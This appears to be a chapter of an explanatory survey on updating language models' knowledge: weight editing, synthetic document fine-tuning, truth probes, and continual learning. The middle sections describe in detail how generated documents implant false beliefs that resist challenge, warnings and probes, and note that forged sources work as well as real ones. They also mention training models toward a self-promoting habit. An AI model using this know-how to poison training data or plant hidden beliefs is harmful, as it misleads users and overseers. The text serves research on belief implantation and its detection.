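Weight editing is most practical for a few corrections with few consequences, in a system where retrieval is impossible or too slow. A developer might use AlphaEdit to change the museum's opening year from 1901 to 1911, then check the model's answers about similar museums. Changing the director is riskier, because the model also has to update who signs the forms while keeping Okafor as the director for earlier years. Editing would be particularly unsuitable for Vietnam's reform, which changed thousands of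 connected place names at once.

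## Changing beliefs by training on documents

A model learns Ruth Okafor's name by predicting documents that mention her, and a developer could teach it Daniel Lindqvist's name in the same way. Few real documents mention Lindqvist's appointment, so a second language model would have to write more. EntiGraph does this to teach a model the contents of a small collection of texts. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) used generated documents to change what a model already believes. Researchers usually test synthetic document fine-tuning with false claims, because a model that starts to assert one probably learned it from the new documents.

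### From one description to 40,000 documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) refined the method and tested how deeply models come to believe what it teaches them. They start by describing, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. For the museum, the description might include Okafor's retirement, Lindqvist's appointment in March and his new duty of signing the loan forms. It can also specify details that a one-sentence edit leaves open, such as whether the length of the year would change if gravity followed a different law.

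A language model then lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, then writes and revises them. For the museum, it might write an interview with Lindqvist, the minutes of a trustees' meeting and a lender's letter about a missing signature. The documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues estimate the cost at about $80 per claim with Claude Haiku 3.5, the model they mostly used.

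The developer then fine-tunes a finished assistant on the documents with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of every generated document. The training program leaves the tag out of the loss, so the model learns what tends to follow the tag without learning to write the tag itself. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

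$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only 64 columns and $A$ only 64 rows. Even an adapter with one column and one row worked well after ten passes through the documents instead of one. ROME's edits also have this rank-one form, so the way training finds a change may matter more than the size of the change.

Models typically began to assert the claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

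### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four levels by how strongly each conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
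| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

The researchers compared the method with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the one that worked best. For weight editing, they split each description into single-sentence facts and inserted them with AlphaEdit. Very short sentences lost the connections between facts, while longer ones blurred the activations that AlphaEdit relies on. AlphaEdit was not designed for this task, but a developer who wanted to update everything about a museum's director would face the same difficulty.

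The researchers measured belief depth, or how closely an implanted claim behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. In the first two tests, Claude judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers, so the scores can hide some uncertainty.

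Results for the first grade need particular care because the researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime. A model whose training data did not cover these events often favoured the false version, in which nothing happened. Llama already favoured many of these false claims before any training on the documents.

### Using the claim in other tasks

One of the false claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, where the temperature matters but isn't the subject. They asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which would differ if ovens ran hotter. They also asked it to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how quickly hotter ovens wear out.

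Models trained on documents generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, except for some egregious ones. Prompted models also used the claims they were given, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Some claims affected answers to questions several steps removed from them. For instance, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Although the training documents were all in English, models gave answers consistent with the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

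Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. More varied documents made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved performance on the indirect tasks. They conclude that varied documents force a model to connect a claim with the rest of its knowledge. Varied documents may also state more of the claim's consequences directly, leaving the model fewer to infer. For example, a document about bakery safety at 450°F would make the question about safety rules much easier. Estimates several steps away from the claim are better evidence that the model reasons from it.

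However, changing one belief does not reliably change others. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on generated documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The training changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions but not their behaviour in practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. Training on political conversations did affect a practical task. The results for documents may differ from those of Slocum and colleagues because a baking temperature directly determines what code for an oven should do, while a fact about factory farming may not determine any particular action.

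### Critique, debate and further thought

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would defend a false belief when challenged, as the registrar would defend hers about Lindqvist if someone merely doubted it. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This barely affected the document-trained models, but the prompted ones often went back to the true answer. In four-turn debates, Claude pointed out contradictions that followed from the false claim. The document-trained models usually kept to the claim, except for some egregious ones, and often tried to persuade Claude.

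For example, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment on abortion in August 2022. After training on documents that said it had passed by 52% to 48%, the model was given one of its own false answers, with a note attributing it to another model with false beliefs. It questioned a detail about when an abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. In a debate about the narrow margin, it cited high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the description its training documents were based on.

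Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. No more than 10% of reasoning traces switched between the false claim and the truth. In one answer, the model wrote that recipes commonly recommend 350°F but still chose 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already believe, and that later models might be better at it.

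A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the false claim. When the researchers told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. They then created situations in which acting on the false claim would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave up the claim much more often than the document-trained one. Pretence therefore poorly explains how the document-trained models treated these two kinds of claim.

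Results for egregious claims were more mixed. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. When given complete descriptions of the real world and the false one, models also tended to reject the egregious claims and choose the real world. It is doubtful that a model that behaves this way has a single belief about gravity.

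Claims that seemed more plausible before training generally took hold better. The researchers measured plausibility by the probability that the model, before training, gave to each claim's false answers on multiple-choice questions. On most measures, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor. Less plausible claims also needed more documents, as one would expect from Bayes' rule. But a Bayesian who knew that all 40,000 documents came from a single description would give them little more weight than the description alone.

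### Argument and evidence

Next-token prediction can therefore implant a claim that a model both uses and defends. This would help if the claim were the true one about Lindqvist, because the model would not go back to Okafor whenever a user insisted. But the training works for false claims too, and a model that has learned one resists sound arguments against it. People also keep beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless, though a careful explanation often corrects those beliefs.

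The trained models did respond to evidence in their context. When Slocum and colleagues gave a trained model a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, its support for the implanted claim fell sharply. This was much more effective than arguing with the model or pointing out contradictions. However, when the search returned the false account, an untrained model often accepted it, even though it had previously known the truth. For most grades, the two effects were about equally strong. The models seem to give a lot of weight to search results, which helps to correct a false belief only if the pages are accurate. Even then, the correction lasts only as long as the page stays in the context.

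### Why two truth probes disagree

Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes, which use the model's activations to classify statements as true or false. They trained an ordinary probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. For most of the claims that weren't egregious, it classified the false statement as true and the original true one as false.

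The ordinary probe also classified most prompted claims as true, even though prompted models often abandoned them under challenge. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of belief. A claim that passes resembles ordinary truths more than ordinary falsehoods in one respect, but it could differ from both in another.

To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues trained what they call adversarial probes, whose training examples include some implanted claims, correctly labelled. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and left 20 further subjects untouched. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, so that it could not simply memorise which claims were false.

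A two-dimensional example shows how the two probes can disagree. Suppose the activations are $(1,0)$ for ordinary truths, $(-1,0)$ for ordinary falsehoods and $(1,-1)$ for an implanted falsehood. Each probe takes the dot product of the activations with its own direction and classifies the statement as true if the result is positive.

| Statement | Ordinary probe, direction $(1,0)$ | Adversarial probe, direction $(1,2)$ |
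|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted falsehood | 1 | −1 |

Both probes classify the ordinary statements correctly. The second number was zero in all of the ordinary probe's training examples, so training gave that probe no information about how to use it. The adversarial probe was also trained on examples of implanted falsehoods, from which it could learn to use the second number.

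Adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The probes found no single direction that both separated the missed claims from truths and worked on other subjects. A more complex classifier, or one applied to a different layer, might have found a difference.

An adversarial probe that detects a false claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The second number in the example could record doubt or something about the documents. It can't just mark a claim as implanted, because some implanted claims were true. If every implanted claim had activations of $(1,-1)$, no probe could classify the true ones as true and the false ones as false. But true and false implanted claims can still differ in other ways. When the researchers examined what one adversarial probe relied on,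 they found features connected with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text seemed. The generated documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Similarly, the registrar might remember that the news about Lindqvist surprised her and still believe it.

The feature for hypothetical situations is more worrying because it suggests that a model may represent some implanted claims partly as suppositions. How models behave when challenged is the better guide here, and it agrees with the probe results at the extremes. Models held the egregious claims least firmly, and both kinds of probe often detected them.

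### What the model takes from a document

Slocum and colleagues rewrote weak documents in different ways to find out what makes such documents effective. Documents worked much better when they agreed with the underlying description and stated the claim directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. Before being trained on the documents, the Llama model rated many of them as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers.

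Models believed claims about as strongly whether the documents attributed them to well-known people and institutions, to plausible invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but the new documents were also more generic, so the cause is unclear.

This appears to conflict with the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which models sometimes learned more from statements marked as coming from a reliable source. But earlier in the same training, that mark had helped indicate which statements were true. A model has to learn from experience that a mark goes with true statements, and Slocum and colleagues' documents gave models no such experience with the names they mentioned. Their result suggests that what a model learned about famous institutions in pretraining has little effect on how much it learns from a new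 document, so a forged letter from the museum's trustees might teach it as much as a real one.

Warnings also had little overall effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document, stating that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false claims and explained what was wrong with them. Both versions reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the other grades. When asked directly, the models recognised the warning and identified the documents as untrustworthy, but training on the documents still made them assert the claims.

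The loss helps explain this, because the document still gives 450°F as the right temperature after the warning, and training rewards the model for predicting those words. The model could in principle have learned to give that temperature only after a warning, but it also did so when there was no warning. By contrast, Ye and colleagues found that in people, such warnings slightly reversed the usual effect of repetition.

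A system prompt that said the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true did prevent the model from learning them. The researchers trained the model on conversations that included this prompt, and the model stopped asserting the claims when the prompt was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a part but not how it ordinarily answers. Alternatively, the model may have learned little because the prompt already contained the false claims, so it could predict the replies from the prompt. But the longer warning also summarised the claims and did not prevent learning, so the instruction to pretend probably mattered. The same instruction was less effective in a document than in a conversation.

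### Unwanted mentions and belief in fictional things

Intensive training on one subject can affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. After training on false documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model brought up the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues had added the ordinary web pages and the tag to prevent this, and the two together greatly reduced such mentions. The trained models still brought up the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

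Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found a more general kind of damage. They trained Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on documents that described an AI model with a particular habit, such as promoting itself. The documents mentioned invented companies and products, which the trained models should now treat as real. The researchers then gave the models prompts about unrelated things, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and measured the probability they assigned to the continuation "real". Tavoxidine does not exist and appeared in none of the documents.

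Before training, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. After training, it gave them 55% and 53%. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. The drift may come only partly from a change in what the model represents as real. When they used truth probes instead of questions, Qwen's scores for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%, while its scores for real things fell from 76% to 60%. By both measures, the model became worse at telling real things from made-up ones.

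The tag also reduced this damage. With it, Qwen's average belief fell from 58.8% to 27.7% for made-up things and from 51.7% to 25.7% for well-known fictional ones. But the tag also weakened the habit the documents were meant to teach. Slocum and colleagues used a similar tag, so their models may have had a milder version of the problem.

### Moving a belief between checkpoints

Nutter and colleagues suspected that training on documents damages what a model learned in post-training. They therefore trained the adapter on the pretrained model, before it became an assistant, and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. They call this grafting. With $\Delta$ for the change learned from the documents,

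$$\theta_\text{post}+\Delta=\theta_\text{base}+\Delta+(\theta_\text{post}-\theta_\text{base}).$$

The right-hand side starts from the pretrained weights, adds the weight change from training on the documents, and then adds the change from the original post-training. Grafting is an approximation, because post-training done after the document training might have changed the weights differently. It works well if the two changes don't interfere much with each other.

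The table shows how strongly the models believed in the invented things from the training documents. The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, between their average belief in real things and in unrelated made-up and fictional ones.

| Model | Belief in things from the documents | Real minus made-up | Real minus well-known fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 25.1% | 87.4 | 84.8 |
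| Qwen, trained as an assistant | 95.1% | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, grafted | 98.1% | 69.7 | 63.0 |
| Llama, before training | 38.5% | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama, trained as an assistant | 94.8% | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama, grafted | 97.8% | 66.1 | 81.2 |

A change in weights can thus transfer a belief from one stage of a model's development to another with less damage to the model's other beliefs. In a test with the publicly documented Olmo 3 models, an adapter trained before post-training could be added after any of the later stages. A developer could train one adapter on documents about Lindqvist and reuse it whenever the assistant's post-training changes.

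Grafted models didn't always act on what they had learned. Llama treated the invented companies as real, but it scored 42.5 out of 100 for showing the intended habit, compared with 74.6 after training as an assistant and 27.2 before any training. The difference was smaller when the researchers implanted five false facts in Qwen. Grafting scored 82 out of 100 for implanting them, compared with 93 for direct training, and avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things.

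### Training a model to accept claims in its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs thousands of new documents and another training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims and 200 to 500 documents for each. Each training example had a claim between the tags, followed by a document about it, and they computed the loss only on the document. They also included some documents about true claims so that the model would not learn to associate the tags with falsehood. Training on ordinary instructions, with no claim or an unrelated one between the tags, taught the model to answer normally when the tags held nothing relevant.

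They then gave the model claims that had not appeared in its training. They counted an answer as belief if it followed the claim and neither the answer nor the written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, the rate rose by an average of about 0.1 for every tenfold increase in claims.

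The 0.09 understates how often the original model went along with the claims. When it did, it almost always said that the information came from the prompt, which counted as a failure. Some of the improvement therefore came from training the model to stop mentioning its source. That makes sense if the aim is to imitate facts learned in pretraining, which also come without a source, but being able to name the source is useful if it later proves unreliable.

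Activations gave some evidence that training had changed more than the model's wording. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates activations in the middle layers into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms appeared often when the original model read a false claim. In the trained model, they were about as rare for a false claim between the tags as for a true one.

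The belief was shallower than one implanted by training on the claim itself. The model abandoned it more often when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The test claims also came from the same generator as the training claims, and the model did worse on false claims from two public collections. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using a claim without citing the prompt raised some scores further, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that those scores are harder to trust because the model was trained directly on the behaviour that the tests measure.

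The trained model kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, whereas models trained on a single claim lost it. Its weights store a general habit of accepting what appears between the tags, but each claim remains in the context and stops affecting the model when removed. A developer could replace Okafor's name with Lindqvist's by changing one line, but the model would accept a false name just as readily.

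## Learning continually without forgetting

A developer who teaches a model about Daniel Lindqvist this month will have other facts to teach it next month. Researchers use the term continual learning for the goal of adding new facts in each round of training without damaging the ones the model already has. This involves a trade-off between keeping old knowledge and the capacity to go on learning, which researchers call plasticity. A model whose weights never change keeps everything it knows but can't learn, while one whose weights change a lot for every new fact learns quickly but loses much of what it knew.

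### How new training erases old knowledge

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. They trained it on sums that included a one, such as 7 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on sums that included a two, such as 2 + 5. Soon after the second stage began, the network could no longer do the first set of sums, which a child would still remember. This is an early example of catastrophic forgetting.

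It follows from how a training step works. A small step that lowers the loss on new text, $L_\text{new}$, changes the loss on old text by about

$$\Delta L_\text{old}\approx -\eta\,\nabla L_\text{old}\cdot\nabla L_\text{new}.$$

Learning the new text also helps with the old if the two gradients point in similar directions, but it raises the loss on the old text if they point in opposing directions. This damage can't be detected from the loss on the new text. For example, in an invented network with two weights, suppose the old gradient is $(1,2)$ and the new one is $(2,-3)$. Their dot product is −4, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the new loss by 0.13 and raises the old loss by 0.04.

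Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained on a long series of tasks got worse at learning new ones, which they called loss of plasticity. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton explains that a network starts with varied random weights and gradually loses that variety as it trains. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding a few units with new random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful.

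Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In his proposed cure, the network learns a separate learning rate for each weight, so most weights barely change when it trains on a new example. But his co-founder Javed says developers couldn't apply these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. For language models, the cure is still a goal of their company, and Sutton hopes to combine the methods successfully in the next couple of years.

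### Mixing in old text

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. If each step in the two-weight example follows the sum of both gradients, the old loss falls by 0.01 instead of rising by 0.04, and the new loss falls by 0.09 instead of 0.13. Replay therefore protects the old knowledge but slows the new learning.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calculates how much old data a model needs to avoid forgetting in a simplified case with one old behaviour and one new one. Supervised training on the new behaviour alone reaches its lowest loss when the old one has disappeared. If old examples make up a share $\lambda$ of the data, the model with the lowest loss produces the old behaviour with probability $\lambda$. A real model can use the prompt to select the appropriate behaviour, so 10% of old text may preserve much more than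 10% of old knowledge.

Developers often lack a model's original training data, but replaying similar text can also reduce forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting when it fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with low-rank adapters. Combining this approximate replay with a weak penalty for departing from the original model's predictions reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task as well as before. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting, but the models learned slightly less. A similar penalty used by Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the damage from teaching new facts.

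Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that replay takes more computation as a model learns more, because there is more to rehearse. It is also hard to choose the right mixture of old data to replay for a model that has been through pretraining and several kinds of post-training.

### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues instead limited which weights could change. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one feed-forward layer with a pool of a million memory slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer runs four searches, each picking the 32 slots whose keys match best, and combines their values. Most of the pool is therefore not used in any one prediction.

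Training all the slots that a new fact used still caused forgetting, because some of them also help with general matters such as grammar. The researchers therefore ranked the slots with a formula from document search:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the new text uses slot $i$, $N$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that accounts for 1% of the new text's look-ups and appears in nine batches scores about 0.046. A slot with 5% of the look-ups that appears in every batch scores zero. The 500 highest-scoring slots could change, and the rest of the model stayed fixed.

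The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in many paraphrases, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with a low-rank adapter, and by only 11% with sparse updates. Sparse updates also taught it the new facts at least as well as the other two methods did. A typical fact involved 100 to 500 slots, although changing 25 was sometimes enough to produce the right answer.

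Part of the difference came from the training rule. Lin and colleagues used a simpler rule for the sparse updates because it reduced forgetting further. When they used that rule for ordinary fine-tuning, the model forgot less but also learned less. When all three methods used the same rule, sparse updates still caused the least forgetting.

This evidence is strong, but it comes from a small model recalling separate facts. It doesn't show whether a model that learned about Lindqvist in this way would also identify him as the person who signs the loan forms. The pool also had to be part of the model from pretraining, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models. It again reports minimal forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

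### Models that write their own training text

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn a passage into better training material. In their method, SEAL, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights reads a passage and lists its implications. SEAL then fine-tunes the model on both and tests it on questions without showing it the passage.

To improve the lists, the researchers had the model write five lists for each of 50 passages and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each list. They then trained the model to write lists more like those that had produced the best answers, and ran the whole procedure twice. The table shows the share of correct answers when the model learned one passage at a time and when it learned 200 together.

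| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's first lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's lists after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned almost nothing from the passages alone, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models need varied text. After two rounds of practice, its lists were more useful than GPT-4.1's, although GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model. The trained model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

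SEAL improves learning but does little to prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The method is also slow. Testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 250 lists in a round one at a time would take two to three hours. Practice requires questions with known answers for every passage.

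The model also has limited control over its own training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself, but that the paper's own method and SEAL let the model choose only training data and settings.

### Fast and slow parts

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose a design from Google in which different parts of a model learn at different speeds. In an ordinary model, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward weights stay fixed after training. Their design, Hope, adds feed-forward blocks that update at rates in between. In simplified form, block $\ell$ changes once every $C_\ell$ tokens:

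$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell-\eta_\ell\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}}\nabla L(\theta_\ell;x_t).$$

A block with $C_\ell=512$ changes four times as often as a block with $C_\ell=2{,}048$. If a fast block loses something while learning new text, a slower one may still have it. The design resembles the brain's fast and slow memory stores but can have more than two speeds.

In one test, models learned two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context and translated phrases into English. An ordinary model did much worse when it learned one language after the other than when it learned each separately. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned the languages in sequence and almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning them separately.

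That shows less interference within a long input, but it doesn't show that a model would remember Lindqvist next month. In one version of the design, a fast block resets to its starting values at the end of its stretch of context. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more.

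### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning may also preserve old knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two in *RL's Razor*, using a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. They trained it to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, either from example answers or by rewarding correct answers. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

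As the reinforcement-learning models improved on the new task, their scores on six older tests, including programming and general knowledge, hardly changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning improved as much only when their scores on the older tests fell substantially, and the difference between the two methods was largest for mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

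Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves a model from its original outputs. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi$ for the trained one, they measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence on prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$D=E_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

They tested this first on a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer when the image showed an even one. A curve based on $D$ accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for at most 58%. Among the language models, a curve based on $D$ accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

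The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives probabilities of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to "9". Removing the wrong answer, "9", and rescaling gives 0.75 to "4" and 0.25 to "8". Of all the distributions that contain only right answers, this one is closest to the original. Reinforcement learning moves the network towards it by sampling the network's own answers and making the right ones more likely. A supervised data set might instead label every even digit "8", which would force the network to put all its probability on an answer that started at 0.2. The proof measures closeness by the divergence with the two distributions swapped, which is 0.22 for the rescaled distribution and 1.61 for the one that always answers "8".

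If this explanation is right, supervised training should cause just as little forgetting when its examples are close to the network's original outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels for the digits were closest to those outputs, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also found that a form of reinforcement learning that used only right answers behaved much like the standard form, so learning from mistakes doesn't seem to be what protects old knowledge.

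Later studies support the practical finding more than the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and with supervised training on answers that reinforcement learning had produced. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would account for about 27% of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on one data set but often with less on another. It had only six results for each combination of model and task, so it is weak evidence against the explanation.

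*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses a form of reinforcement learning whose target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so part of the advantage comes from the chosen target. That can't explain Shenfeld and colleagues' results, since they added no penalty for moving away from the original model.

Developers may be able to get the same benefit without a reward. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a later method in which one copy of a model sees a demonstration and guides another copy's own attempts at the task. The method also reduced forgetting while the model learned new skills.

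### Whether rewards teach new facts

Most of these experiments taught skills, and reward training is probably much less useful for new facts, because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces. If a model gives "Lindqvist" a probability of 0.001, the chance that the name appears at least once in 16 attempts is 1.6%. At a probability of 0.2, the chance is 97%. Rewards could therefore help a model recall a name it has partly learned, but they would rarely teach it a new one.

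For a new fact, there may also be no right answer close to the original model's outputs. Raising the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 1 gives a divergence of 6.9 on that question, by the same measure as in the digit example, whichever training method the developer uses. The developer would then try to keep the change from affecting other questions, as sparse updates try to do. SEAL uses rewards to teach the model to write useful lists, a skill that suits rewards, and uses next-token prediction to teach the facts themselves.

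### Keeping facts outside the weights

A developer can avoid the problem by storing new facts outside the model, where software can look them up and add them to the context. A record of Lindqvist's appointment can include its date and a link to the trustees' announcement. Correcting the record doesn't affect the model's other knowledge. If the announcement turns out to be a forgery, the museum can find and delete every record that came from it.

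In Ren and colleagues' comparison, looking facts up worked much better than editing weights, but the model still failed more than half of the questions that depended on the new facts. One reason may be that a stored fact remains separate from the rest of the model's knowledge. If someone asks who should sign the form for a borrowed painting, the search may return records about paintings and loans but miss the one about the appointment. The model must then rely on its weights, and may confidently name Ruth Okafor. The registrar, by contrast, doesn't have to search for Lindqvist's name whenever a question involves him. Someone also has to decide what to do with the old record. Deleting it would lose the fact that Okafor was director until March, but leaving it undated would give the model two current directors.

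Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is currently the natural solution for facts, but doubt that it would work for reasoning or programming. A programmer who has fixed many bugs gets better at finding the next one, even though there may be no single earlier case worth looking up. Lin and colleagues want models to store their mistakes and also learn general lessons from them.

### Updates after release

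Cursor's models change after release and also have to avoid forgetting. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed says that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it had already learned, and that Cursor avoids this by combining data from many users into one update. He describes the process as an outsider, so his account doesn't show that a released model can keep learning facts without forgetting others. The Alder Museum also has only one announcement about one director, not data from many users, and the quickest way to use it is still to put it in the model's context.
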